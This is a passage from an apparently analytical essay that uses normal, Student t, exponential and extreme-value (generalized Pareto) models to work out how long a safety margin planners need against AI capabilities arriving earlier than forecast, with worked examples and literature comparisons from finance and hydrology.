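| 5 years | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 years | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 15 months | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 0.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 18 days | 0.01 | 4.95 | 4.6 |

The log scale treats doubling and halving the speed of progress as errors of equal size, 0.7 in each direction. If uncertain speed were the only cause of errors, and progress were equally likely to be faster or slower by any given factor, the long late tail would disappear on this scale. A longer early tail in y would therefore suggest a change of method, a large step, feedback or a mistaken view of how close the threshold was. But such a tail is only a clue, because feedback also makes the ratio smaller at longer horizons.

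Early errors on this scale can be arbitrarily large. If a capability needs one more breakthrough, the chance of exceeding y halves with each increase of 0.7 once y is large, so the tail is exponential. The tail is thinner if several breakthroughs have to happen in sequence, and thinner still in the model of Li and colleagues, which has infinitely many steps. The tail in y would be strictly heavy only if extremely early arrivals were more common than they would be with a single breakthrough that has a constant chance of happening.

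Even then, the heavy tail might matter little to a planner. Arriving after 18 days instead of six months makes a large difference on the log scale, but it adds only five months to an error that is already 4.5 years. The log scale also magnifies small mistakes in dating a milestone. ChatGPT met five milestones about three months after the 2022 survey ended. If it had met them after four months, each log error would have been 0.3 smaller, even though the milestones would have arrived only a month later.

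A planner can calculate a margin on either scale, because quantiles convert exactly. If the 95% quantile of y is 0.66, the arrival ratio is 0.52, so the 5% margin is 2.4 years for a five-year forecast and about one year for a two-year forecast. The median converts in the same way, so when all the horizons are equal, a forecaster who is typically early in years is also typically early in ratios. Means and standard deviations do not convert. For example, if two capabilities are each forecast to arrive in five years, and one arrives after 2.5 years and the other after 10, the mean log error is zero but the mean earliness is −1.25 years.

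Thresholds that a model has already passed do not fit on the log scale. If someone forecasts that a capability will arrive in five years, but it arrived three months ago, earliness is 5.25 years and the arrival ratio is negative, so it has no logarithm. An analyst has to count these cases separately. If they make up 3% of the thresholds that planners prepare for, no margin can bring the average shortfall probability below 3%.

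## How much protection does a margin based on standard deviations lose?

A margin designed to fail 5% of the time fails 12.6% of the time if capabilities typically arrive half a standard deviation early, and about 7% of the time if the errors have a long early tail. Heavy tails on both sides make the same margin fail less often than intended. They make a margin too short only when the planner is aiming for a much lower failure rate, such as 1%.

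These results come from changing one property of the errors at a time while keeping their standard deviation, σ, fixed. In the running example, the forecast is for five years ahead and σ is 1.5 years, so the formula for normally distributed errors gives margins of 2.5 years for a 5% risk and 3.5 years for a 1% risk. The calculations at first assume that the planner knows σ exactly.

### Early bias

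Suppose capabilities typically arrive half a standard deviation early, which is nine months in the running example, and the errors are otherwise normal. A planner who ignores the bias still sets the margin at 1.645σ, but the typical error has already used up 0.5σ of it. The shortfall probability is

P(Z > 1.645 − 0.5) = P(Z > 1.145) = 12.6%

where Z is a standard normal variable. The 1% margin fails 3.4% of the time and the 0.1% margin 0.5% of the time. The same nine months therefore multiply a 5% risk by 2.5 and a 0.1% risk by almost 5, because a normal curve falls more steeply further from its centre.

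The failure rate rises quickly with the bias. A margin meant to fail 5% of the time fails 8% of the time if capabilities typically arrive a quarter of a standard deviation early, and 26% of the time if they typically arrive a full standard deviation early. If they typically arrive half a standard deviation late, it fails only 1.6% of the time.

Adding the nine months of bias to the margin corrects it, raising the 5% margin to 3.2 years and the 1% margin to 4.2 years. *Correcting Heterogeneous and Biased Forecast Error at Intel for Supply Chain Optimization* describes a similar correction for stocks of boxed processors. In 2008 Intel introduced algorithms that adjusted its inventory targets for biased forecasts and for errors that were not normally distributed or that differed in kind. An AI planner has a harder task because the record suggests an early bias for written and coding tests but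 gives only a rough idea of its size.

### A long early tail

For skewed errors, a convenient example is an exponential distribution, shifted so that its mean is zero. Most capabilities then arrive somewhat late, never by more than one standard deviation, and a few arrive very early. The chance that earliness exceeds k standard deviations is

P(E > kσ) = e^(−(1 + k))

With k = 1.645 this gives 7.1%, and with k = 2.326 it gives 3.6%. To find the margin that the planner really needs, we set the probability equal to α and solve for k:

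k = −ln(α) − 1

The result is 2.0 standard deviations for a 5% risk and 3.6 for a 1% risk, or 3.0 and 5.4 years.

A margin set for a 1% risk leaves a 3.6% risk if the errors are skewed and a 3.4% risk if they are biased. Bringing the risk back to 1% takes 23 more months of margin for the skewed errors, but only nine for the biased ones. The skewed errors have an exponential tail, which thins out slowly, so each extra month of margin removes less risk than it would under a normal curve.

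A margin loses less protection when the skew is milder. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2. A gamma distribution with a skewness of 1 is a related curve with a shorter tail. Under it, a margin meant to fail 5% of the time fails 6.8% of the time, and one meant to fail 1% of the time fails 2.7% of the time. Achieving the intended rates would require margins of 2.8 and 4.5 years.

In the exponential example, the mean error is zero but the median capability arrives 0.31σ late, which hides some of the harm. If half the capabilities came early and half late, the whole curve would lie 0.31σ further towards early arrival. The 5% margin would then fail 9.7% of the time, and the 1% margin 4.9%. So a planner who has checked that early and late arrivals are equally common can still face about five times the intended 1% risk.

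### A long late tail

If we reverse the exponential curve, the long tail is on the late side and no capability arrives more than one standard deviation early. Both normal margins are longer than that, so they never fail. A margin of 1.4 years would be enough for a 5% risk and 1.5 years for a 1% risk. A planner who used the normal margins would therefore finish about one year earlier than necessary for the 5% risk and two years earlier for the 1% risk.

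The waste can be worse when the speed of progress is uncertain. In the earlier example, the median wait is 4.2 years, and the errors also have a standard deviation of about 4.2 years, mostly because of very late arrivals. Multiplying that standard deviation by 1.645 gives a 5% margin of 6.9 years. This is longer than the median wait, so the safeguard would have to be ready before the forecast was made. A margin of 2.8 years would be enough.

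### Heavy tails on both sides

The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of √3, so dividing its quantiles by √3 gives margins for errors with a standard deviation of one. Shaw (2011) made this calculation for investment losses in *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations*. The table shows the required margin, measured in standard deviations. The 5% column comes from standard t tables and the other three from Shaw.

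| Distribution of errors | 5% risk | 2.5% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 1.96 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Student t, 6 degrees of freedom | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 4.25 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.51 | 1.96 | 2.65 | 5.07 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.36 | 1.84 | 2.62 | 5.90 |

With three degrees of freedom, the 5% margin in the running example is only 2.0 years, five months less than the normal formula gives. The 1% margin is 3.9 years, five months more. If a planner uses the normal formula, the 5% margin has a 3.3% chance of falling short, the 1% margin has a 1.4% chance, and the 0.1% margin has a 0.6% chance. Shaw remarks that someone who looked only at the 2.5% losses could easily conclude that the normal distribution was adequate, or even conservative.

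### Why the curves cross

When the standard deviation is fixed, heavy tails can shorten a margin because a few large errors mean the rest must be smaller. If 100 errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, their squares add up to 225. If two of the capabilities arrive 4.5 years early and two arrive 4.5 years late, the squares of those four errors add up to 81. That leaves 144 for the other 96 errors, so their standard deviation is only 1.22 years.

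If those 96 errors are roughly normal, two large and three ordinary early errors exceed a margin of 2.3 years, which is a 5% risk. The normal formula gives a longer margin than necessary for that risk, 2.5 years. For a 1% risk, however, its margin of 3.5 years is too short. Any margin below 4.5 years fails for both large early errors, which is 2% of the time, so the planner needs 4.5 years.

The same thing happens with smooth curves. Compared with a normal distribution of equal standard deviation, the t distribution with three degrees of freedom has more errors within about 0.6σ of the centre, fewer between 0.6σ and 2.8σ, and more beyond 2.8σ. For margins shorter than 2.1σ, the shortage in the middle range outweighs the excess in the tail, so a shortfall is less likely under the t distribution. At 2.1σ, both distributions give a shortfall probability of 1.8%. Reducing the risk below 1.8%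 requires a longer margin under the t distribution than under the normal.

Other distributions also show this pattern. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) starts from normal errors and lets their standard deviation vary slightly from case to case. This moves probability from the "shoulders", between 0.66σ and 2.13σ on each side, to the peak and the tails. *Comparison results for Garch processes* (2012) shows that if two symmetric densities with equal variance cross four times in this way, the one with the higher peak and tails also has the higher kurtosis.

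In *A Non-Gaussian Approach to Risk Measures*, Bormetti, Cisana and colleagues calculated the degrees of freedom at which the t and normal margins are equal. They found 2.44 for a 1% risk, 3.21 for 2% and 32 for 4%. A t distribution with more degrees of freedom than the value for a given risk needs a longer margin than the normal one, and one with fewer needs a shorter margin. For a 5% risk the value is far above 100, so almost every t distribution needs a shorter margin.

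Extremely heavy tails can shorten even a 1% margin when it is measured in standard deviations. With 2.25 degrees of freedom, Shaw's figure is 2.00σ, compared with 2.33σ for the normal distribution. The rare errors are so large that they account for most of the standard deviation, so 2σ is already far from the centre. With two degrees of freedom or fewer, the standard deviation is infinite, so a margin can't be set as a multiple of it.

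Heavy tails of this kind occur in practice. Bormetti and colleagues estimated between 2.9 and 3.5 degrees of freedom for about four years of daily returns on two Italian shares and two share indexes. *Not Normal* (2016) reports t distributions with very few degrees of freedom for the errors of scientific measurements. Neither result measures the tails of AI forecast errors, but three degrees of freedom is not an absurd assumption.

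Some evidence supports the normal formula. In *Robustness of the normal approximation of lead-time demand in a distribution setting*, Tyworth and O'Neill compared it with a theoretically correct method for fast-selling finished goods. It performed well on both cost and the share of demand met in seven major industry groups. However, *Nonparametric Safety Stock Dimensioning* (2025) criticises the common assumption of normal demand because real demand is often intermittent and highly skewed. The formula probably suits fast-selling goods better than capability forecasts, because demand over a delivery period is the sum of many separate purchases, whereas one model release can move a capability's arrival by years.

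### How long the safeguard is late

The next table shows, for the running example, how long people go without protection when a margin fails, which the shortfall probability does not measure. The last two columns average this time over all forecasts, using zero for those where the safeguard was ready. Arrivals more than five years early are impossible, so the calculation treats them as arrivals today.

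| Errors | How often the 5% margin fails | Average delay when it fails | Average over all forecasts, 5% margin | Average over all forecasts, 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 7.5 months | 11 days | 2 days |
| Early bias of 0.5σ | 12.6% | 9 months | 34 days | 7 days |
| Long early tail (exponential) | 7.1% | 15 months | 32 days | 12 days |
| Heavy tails (t, three degrees of freedom) | 3.3% | 13 months | 13 days | 5 days |

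With heavy tails, the 5% margin fails less often than a planner intends, but each failure lasts much longer, so the average time without protection is slightly higher than with normal errors. Bormetti and colleagues found a similar difference for investment losses. When they compared the average loss beyond the margin instead of the margin itself, the t and normal distributions gave equal losses at 2.51 degrees of freedom for a 5% risk and 2.09 for a 1% risk. With three degrees of freedom, the average loss at 5% is therefore larger under the t distribution than under the normal. The lower failure rate at 5% should reassure only a planner who cares about how often the safeguard is late and not about how long.

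### When past errors do not include the large ones

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the true standard deviation, σ. In practice the planner estimates σ from a small sample, and if that sample contains no large errors, the estimate is too low. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the extreme example of a million numbers that all equal −1, except one that equals one million. Their standard deviation is 1,000, but anyone whose sample misses the one large number will calculate zero.

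In the earlier example of 100 errors, 4% are 4.5 years in size, and half of those large errors are early. The rest have a standard deviation of 1.22 years. A sample of 20 independent errors has a 44% chance of containing none of the large ones. If it contains none, the planner will estimate σ at about 1.22 years instead of 1.5, which makes a margin based on σ shorter.

| Estimate of σ | 5% margin | True risk | 1% margin | True risk |
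|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years (correct) | 2.5 years | 4.1% | 3.5 years | 2.2% |
| 1.22 years (no large errors in the sample) | 2.0 years | 6.8% | 2.8 years | 3.0% |

The 5% margin changes from slightly too long to too short. A sample has a 37% chance of containing exactly one large error, which gives a variance estimate close to the true value. The remaining samples contain two or more large errors and give an estimate that is too high. The estimated variance is therefore correct on average over many samples, but a planner has only one.

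Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, derives a formula for how much of a distribution lies beyond the largest value in a sample. We can apply it to the Pareto distribution, a standard model for a heavy tail on one side, with a tail that thins out at the same rate as the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. For n observations, the average share of the mean square that lies beyond the largest one is about

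0.89 / ∛n

This is a third for 20 observations and still 9% for 1,000. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found a related problem in simulations that estimated the probability of rare events directly from samples. With 1,000 observations, the estimates for thin-tailed data were inaccurate, but their range included the true probability. The estimates for heavy-tailed data tended to be too low.

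Planners can also underestimate σ by mistaking the average size of past errors for their standard deviation. Taleb and Dan Goldstein told investment professionals and graduate students in financial engineering that a share moved by 1% a day on average, up or down, and asked for the standard deviation. Almost all answered 1%, but for normal returns it is about 1.25%. A planner who reads that past forecasts missed by 1.2 years on average could make the same mistake. If the errors are normal, their standard deviation is 1.5 years, and a margin calculated from 1.2 years would fail about 9.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

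### When is a symmetric margin too short?

A symmetric margin is too short exactly when the (1 − α) quantile of earliness is larger than zσ. An approximation known as the Cornish–Fisher formula, which Barczy, Dudás and Gáll (2018), in *On approximations of Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall involving kurtosis*, compare with several alternatives, shows how each property of the errors affects that quantile:

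M ≈ μ + σ [z + (γ/6)(z² − 1) + (κ/24)(z³ − 3z) − (γ²/36)(2z³ − 5z)]

Here μ is the mean earliness, γ the skewness and κ the excess kurtosis. The symmetric margin is too short if the terms other than zσ add up to more than zero.

The mean earliness, μ, has the same effect at every level of risk. The term with γ alone is zero at z = 1, so an early skew lengthens the margin only when the accepted risk is below about 16%. The kurtosis term is zero at z = √3, so heavy tails lengthen the margin when the accepted risk is below 4.2% and shorten it when the risk is higher. The final term corrects for large skewness.

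For the exponential errors, with a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, the formula gives margins of 2.02σ and 3.69σ, close to the exact values of 2.00σ and 3.61σ. It is not always this accurate. Barczy and colleagues cite advice to use a simpler version, which leaves out kurtosis, only up to a skewness of about 1 to 1.2. The full formula also fails for a t distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom, because its kurtosis is infinite.

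An early bias always makes a symmetric margin less safe, but it doesn't prove that the margin is too short, because another fault can make the margin longer than necessary. With three degrees of freedom, the 5% margin is five months longer than it needs to be, so it would still be long enough if capabilities typically came four months early. With the long late tail, it could still be long enough if they typically came a year early.

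### The cost of each fault in years

| Errors | Margin needed for 5% | Compared with the normal formula | Margin needed for 1% | Compared with the normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 years | – | 3.5 years | – |
| Early bias of 0.5σ | 3.2 years | 9 months longer | 4.2 years | 9 months longer |
| Long early tail | 3.0 years | 6 months longer | 5.4 years | 23 months longer |
| Heavy tails on both sides | 2.0 years | 5 months shorter | 3.9 years | 5 months longer |
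| Long late tail | 1.4 years | 13 months shorter | 1.5 years | 24 months shorter |

At a 5% risk, bias reduces lead time the most, followed by a long early tail, and heavy tails don't reduce it at all. At a 1% risk, the long early tail has the largest effect, followed by bias and then heavy tails. These rankings depend on the sizes chosen for the example. At a 5% risk, for instance, a bias of less than six months would reduce lead time by less than the exponential early tail does.

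The 5.4-year margin for the long early tail is longer than the forecast horizon, so in practice the planner would need the safeguard today. If we exclude arrivals before today, which are impossible, and spread their probability over the rest of the curve, the 1% margin is 4.2 years, and the long early tail adds about as much to the margin as the bias does.

Limiting the risk to 0.1% would require a margin of 8.9 years with either the long early tail or the heavy tails, compared with 4.6 years for normal errors. On a five-year forecast, a planner therefore can't rely on a margin to keep the risk that low unless the errors are close to normal far out in the tail.

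## Can extreme-value theory estimate the tail from a few dozen forecasts?

A few dozen forecasts are too few to set a 1% margin with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values. The theory provides a family of curves for the tail, so a planner doesn't have to assume that errors are normal. But the choice of curve depends on the shape parameter ξ, which a small sample can barely constrain. In the example below, the same forty errors are compatible with a 1% margin of either a little over four years or almost seven years.

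### Fitting a curve to the large errors alone

The peaks-over-threshold method, which hydrologists use for floods and insurers use for large claims, fits a curve only to the large errors, whereas the normal formula uses every error. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a threshold u, such as two years early.
2. Keep the k errors that are larger than u and subtract u from each. An error of 3.5 years leaves an excess of 1.5 years.
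3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses.
4. Read the required quantile off the fitted curve.

The generalized Pareto distribution gives the chance that an excess is larger than x:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β, measured in years, sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than β/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/β), an exponential tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy.

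Suppose we know a capability will arrive at least two years early. On average, it will arrive a further β/(1 − ξ) earlier than that. If β is one year, this is 10 months for ξ = −0.2, 12 months for ξ = 0 and 17 months for ξ = 0.3. If we know it will be at least three years early, the averages are 8, 12 and 22 months, so when the tail is heavy (ξ > 0), the expected further error grows as the known error grows.

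A theorem that Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved in the 1970s justifies using this curve. As the threshold u rises towards the largest possible error,

P(E − u > x | E > u) → (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β depends on u. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, note that the conditions behind such results hold for essentially all common distributions. The theorem does for large values what the result about averages does for the normal curve.

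The quantile follows from the fitted curve. If k of n errors exceed u, the chance that an error exceeds some larger value q is about (k/n)(1 + ξ(q − u)/β)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for q gives

q = u + (β/ξ)[((n/k)(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1]

or, when ξ is zero, q = u − β ln((n/k)(1 − p)). Hoffmann and Börner (2019), in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment*, use this formula for financial losses. For a planner, p = 95% gives the 5% margin and p = 99% the 1% margin.

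The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary errors, which may not follow the curve, but low enough to leave enough excesses to fit. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to choose it and say that a fit needs at least about 20 excesses, however large the sample is.

The theorem describes a limit, and real thresholds can be far from it. For normal errors, ξ is zero in the limit. But Belzile and Davison (2021), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, calculate that the best-fitting value is about −0.18 at a threshold exceeded by 3.3% of normal errors, and about −0.4 at one exceeded by 20%. So an analyst who fits the largest fifth of the errors and finds ξ = 0 has found a tail heavier than the normal one.

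### Forty errors, eight of them large

Suppose an analyst has 40 independent errors from ten-year forecasts. Eight of the capabilities came more than two years early, and the fitted scale β is one year. With n/k = 40/8 = 5, a 1% risk and ξ = 0, the formula gives a margin of 2 − ln(5 × 0.01), or 5.0 years. The table shows the margins for three values of ξ.

| ξ | 5% margin | 1% margin | 0.1% margin | Standard error of ξ | Standard error of the 1% margin |
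|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.2 years | 4.3 years | 5.3 years | 0.28 | 0.6 years |
| 0 | 3.4 years | 5.0 years | 7.3 years | 0.35 | 1.2 years |
| 0.3 | 3.7 years | 6.9 years | 15.0 years | 0.46 | 3.1 years |

The choice of ξ changes the 5% margin by six months and the 1% margin by more than two and a half years. About two of the 40 errors should lie beyond the 5% margin, so the data still constrain it. On average, fewer than one should lie beyond the 1% margin, so that margin depends largely on the shape of the curve.

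The data can't settle which row is right. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is

(1 + ξ)/√k

With eight excesses, the standard error is between about 0.3 and 0.5. If the true value is zero, an estimate of −0.2 or 0.3 would be less than one standard error away. The last column of the table also accounts for uncertainty in β and in the share of errors above the threshold.

The standard error can be larger in real data than the formula predicts. In 2021 Belzile and Davison fitted the same distribution to the ages of Italians who lived to at least 105, where a negative ξ would mean that human life has an upper limit. With 3,836 people, the standard error of ξ was 0.02. For the 34 people who passed 111, it was 0.30, compared with 0.18 from the formula. Some of these people were still alive when the study ended, and others entered it only after reaching 105, so their records contained less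 information than complete lifetimes.

### What happens in small samples

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the values of ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable. Belzile and Davison tested this method on thousands of samples simulated from generalized Pareto distributions with known ξ. In samples of up to 60 excesses, the estimates of ξ tended to be too low. The estimates of β tended to be too high, which partly offset this, but extrapolation far into the tail still underestimated the size of extreme events. A planner relying on these estimates would set the margin too short.

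Hoffmann and Börner seem to contradict this. They calculated that estimates of the 99.9% quantile from samples of 50 to 1,000 excesses are too high on average, by an amount that grows with ξ. The variance also grows with ξ, so the method is least accurate for heavy tails, where planners need it most.

Both results can be true because overestimating ξ raises the margin more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true ξ in our example is zero, so the correct 1% margin is 5.0 years. An analyst who estimates −0.3 gets 4.0 years, and one who estimates 0.3 gets 6.9 years. These margins average 5.4 years, which is too high even though the two estimates of ξ average to the true value. Across many samples, a few very large margin estimates can raise the average while most estimates are too low. Belzile and Davison excluded the very large ones by dropping the highest and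 lowest tenth of their simulated estimates before averaging. A planner has only one sample, so the typical estimate, which is probably too low, matters more than the average.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. The usual method, adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error, gave upper limits that were too low about 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Belzile and Davison say that nobody should use such intervals for extreme quantiles. Profile likelihood intervals, which include every value that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, did much better, but their upper limits could still be too low more than twice as often as intended. A further refinement gave accurate intervals with more than about 50 excesses. With only 20, the refined intervals were up to twice as wide as the profile ones and still unreliable.

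A model fitted to a few decades of data can badly underestimate the risk of an extreme event. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the coastal state of Vargas, Venezuela, causing landslides that killed an estimated 30,000 people. One simple model fitted to the yearly rainfall maxima up to 1998 implied that such an event would happen about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable figures.

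### Bias corrections and L-moments

Statisticians have proposed several repairs. The most direct is to estimate the bias and subtract it. For β = 1, Hoffmann and Börner approximate the bias of the 99.9% quantile of the excesses by

B = 10^((7ξ + 3)/2) / k

With 100 excesses and ξ = 0.3, the formula gives a bias of about 3.5 years when the true value is 23 years. With eight excesses, it gives 44 years, so subtracting the bias would leave a negative quantile. Hoffmann and Börner derived the formula for 50 or more excesses, and it does not work for eight. Subtracting the estimated bias always shortens the margin, whereas correcting for the downward bias in Belzile and Davison's simulations would lengthen it.

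Other corrections deal with a threshold that is too low for the generalized Pareto curve to fit well. Troop and colleagues estimate how far the true tail departs from the curve, which lets them lower the threshold and use more of the data, but their method applies only when ξ is positive. *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (Beirlant, Maribe and colleagues, 2018) extends such corrections to every ξ above −1/2. It also shows an earlier correction applied to Belgian car insurance claims, which gave a ξ of around 0.5 from the largest 200 or more claims but only 0.3 to 0.4 from fewer. A planner with 40 forecasts has too few to check whether the estimate would change in the same way.

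L-moments avoid the large swings that come from squaring or cubing errors. They are weighted averages of the sorted excesses, and a simple version needs only two. Let a₀ be the ordinary average of the excesses. Let a₁ be an average in which the smallest excess gets a weight of 1, the largest gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced weights in between. Then

ξ = 2 − a₀/(a₀ − 2a₁)

β = 2a₀a₁/(a₀ − 2a₁)

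For example, eight invented excesses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.7 and 3.1 years have an average, a₀, of 1. The weighted sum is 1.8, and dividing it by eight gives a₁ = 0.225. So ξ is 0.18, β is 0.82, and the 1% margin is 5.3 years. The next table shows the effect of changing only the largest error.

| Largest error | ξ | β | 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 years early | −0.06 | 0.93 | 4.5 years |
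| 5.1 years early | 0.18 | 0.82 | 5.3 years |
| 6.1 years early | 0.33 | 0.75 | 5.9 years |

The arrival date of one capability therefore determines whether the tail appears bounded or heavy. Using L-moments makes the calculation more stable but adds no information beyond what the eight excesses contain.

*Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* points out that maximum likelihood can break down in small samples because the likelihood sometimes has no local maximum. *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models* (2021) cites earlier work in which L-moments had smaller errors than the alternatives for small and moderate flood samples when ξ was above 0.2. But when Nombebe, Allison and colleagues (2022) compared about eight techniques on heavy-tailed samples in *On fitting the Lomax distribution*, none was best throughout. They recommend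 a bias-corrected form of maximum likelihood for larger samples. For smaller ones, they prefer a method that minimises the distance between the fitted curve and the data.

### Borrowing the shape from other data

Flood hydrologists often have only a short record for the river they study. *Usefulness of the Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo Model* (2008) warns that estimates from small samples can be unreliable for floods rarer than once in 20 years, mainly because the estimate of ξ varies so much. A once-in-20-years flood has a 5% chance of happening in any year, so hydrologists' estimates can become unreliable at about the same point in the tail as a planner's.

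Hydrologists respond by estimating ξ partly from other rivers. They use those rivers to set a prior, a probability distribution for ξ chosen before looking at the local record. They then multiply the prior by the likelihood of the local data, which gives more weight to values of ξ that are common elsewhere.

The strength of a prior can be expressed as a number of imaginary observations, an idea that Bousquet and Keller (2017), in *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, develop for extreme-value models. When ξ is near zero, k excesses estimate it with a standard error of about 1/√k. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15 is therefore worth 1/0.15², or about 44 excesses. If eight real excesses suggest that ξ is 0.3, the combined estimate is roughly

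(44 × 0 + 8 × 0.3)/52 = 0.05

With β still at one year, the 1% margin falls from 6.9 to 5.2 years. This margin now depends mostly on the prior, so its reliability depends on the data used to set that prior.

This also happens with floods. *A regional Bayesian POT model for flood frequency analysis* (2008) combined information from other sites with as little as five years of local records. The local records made the estimates of every parameter except the shape more precise. Hydrologists also disagree about how strong the prior should be. *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data* (2019) described a widely used prior as slightly too informative for its data and replaced it with one that allows a wider range of tails.

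A planner would first need other sets of forecasts to draw on, as hydrologists draw on records from other rivers. The largest collection described so far is Farmer and Lafond's set of technology cost forecasts, whose errors showed little sign of heavy tails. But costs rarely change as abruptly as AI benchmark scores do when a new model comes out, so a prior taken from cost forecasts could rule out the sudden early arrivals that the margin is meant to cover. It would be safer to give such a prior only as much weight as a few excesses, rather than several dozen.

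### What the forecast horizon says about ξ

A capability that does not exist yet can arrive ahead of its forecast date by at most the forecast horizon. The early tail therefore has an end, and the shape parameter ξ must be negative when errors are measured in calendar years. Similarly, *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) gives more prior weight to values of ξ between −0.5 and 0, because fits to yearly maximum temperatures often imply an upper limit.

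For AI arrival dates, ξ could be even lower. Suppose a capability needs one more breakthrough, which has a constant chance of happening at any time. The chance that it arrives within a short time w after the forecast is made is then roughly proportional to w. Very early dates are about equally likely, which corresponds to ξ = −1. If the capability needs two such breakthroughs in sequence, the chance is proportional to w² and ξ is −1/2. With m breakthroughs, ξ is −1/m. Maximum likelihood has its usual properties only when ξ is above −1/2, so the standard errors given earlier would not apply to a capability that needs one or two breakthroughs.

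The limit helps more when the horizon is shorter. In the ten-year example, the curve with ξ = 0.3 puts about 0.3% of all errors beyond ten years, which is a third of the 1% tail. The curve with ξ = 0 puts less than 0.01% there, so it could still be a good approximation. For five-year forecasts with the same threshold and scale, even the curve with ξ = 0 puts the whole 1% tail beyond the limit. Only curves with ξ at or below −1/3 end within five years, and they give a 1% margin of at most 3.9 years.

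Alternatively, the analyst can fit the curve to the log error, which is the negative logarithm of the arrival ratio and has no upper limit. On that scale, the breakthrough model gives ξ = 0 however many breakthroughs remain. Suppose eight of 40 log errors exceed 0.5, which is about two years early on a five-year forecast, and β is also 0.5. Converting the 1% quantile back to years gives margins of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.7 years for ξ = −0.2, 0 and 0.3. These margins span only about nine months because a five-year forecast can't be more than five years early. On a 20-year forecast, the same log errors would give margins spanning almost three years.

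### Which AI forecasts belong in the same sample?

The method assumes that all the errors come from one distribution. Mixing forecast horizons violates this assumption. Suppose 20 of the 40 forecasts are for one year ahead and 20 are for ten years ahead. A capability forecast to arrive in one year can't arrive two years early, so all eight excesses come from the ten-year forecasts. The share above the threshold is therefore 40% for the ten-year forecasts, compared with 20% for the full sample. With ξ at zero, the 5% margin for a ten-year forecast should be 4.1 years instead of 3.4. Log errors from different horizons are easier to combine if forecasters make similar proportional errors at each horizon.

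Conditions also change, and the direction of forecasters' errors has changed with them since the 1960s. For rainfall in Padua, which varies by season, Belzile and Davison used only July to September and still had 3,311 wet days. Keeping only AI forecasts made since 2022 would leave almost none. For flood levels in Venice, they could model a rise in the typical level over time because they had more than a century of records.

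When several errors share a cause, the traditional approach is to treat them as a cluster and keep only the largest. If five of the eight excesses shared ChatGPT as their cause, this would leave four and, for ξ = 0, raise the standard error of the estimate of ξ from 0.35 to 0.5.

Unresolved forecasts are easier to handle here than elsewhere because the threshold determines when to include them. A capability is more than u years early only if it arrives before F − u. If that date passes without an arrival, the forecast can't produce an excess, even if the capability is still years away. An analyst can therefore include every forecast for which F − u has passed. If the 40 forecasts were only the resolved ones, and 60 unresolved ones were also past that date, including them would lower the share above the threshold from 20% to 8%. With ξ at zero, the 5% margin would fall from 3.4 to 2.5 years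 and the 1% margin from 5.0 to 4.1.

Extreme-value theory works here only if someone listed the forecasts before knowing the results. When analysts stop collecting data because of a disaster, as could have happened in Vargas, the last observation is the largest ever seen, and treating it like any other overstates the risk. A set of AI forecasts collected because of a surprising result would have a similar bias.

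### How many errors would be enough?

Whether a few dozen forecasts are enough depends on ξ, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. The table shows how many independent errors are needed to reduce the standard error of the 1% margin to six months, if a fifth of the errors exceed a two-year threshold and β is one year.

| True ξ | Excesses needed | Total errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13 | 70 |
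| 0 | 48 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 314 | 1,600 |

These figures come from large-sample formulas, so the smallest ones understate how much data is needed. The figure of 13 excesses is below the minimum of about 20 that Belzile and Davison recommend, and getting 20 would take 100 errors. To distinguish a heavy tail with ξ = 0.3 from an exponential one 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a test would need about 83 excesses, or roughly 420 errors. The AI record is probably equivalent to fewer than twenty independent errors, which would leave about four excesses.

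A useful sample would therefore need several hundred date forecasts, registered in advance, about capabilities that don't all depend on the same few models. The forecasts would need similar horizons, and each would need an exact threshold for when the capability counts as achieved. Analysts could estimate the tail before every capability had arrived. If the tail covers arrivals more than two years early, five-year forecasts made in 2026 could all enter the calculation in 2029, because analysts would know by then which capabilities had arrived that early.

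## What can be said about the tail without assuming its shape, or with very few errors?

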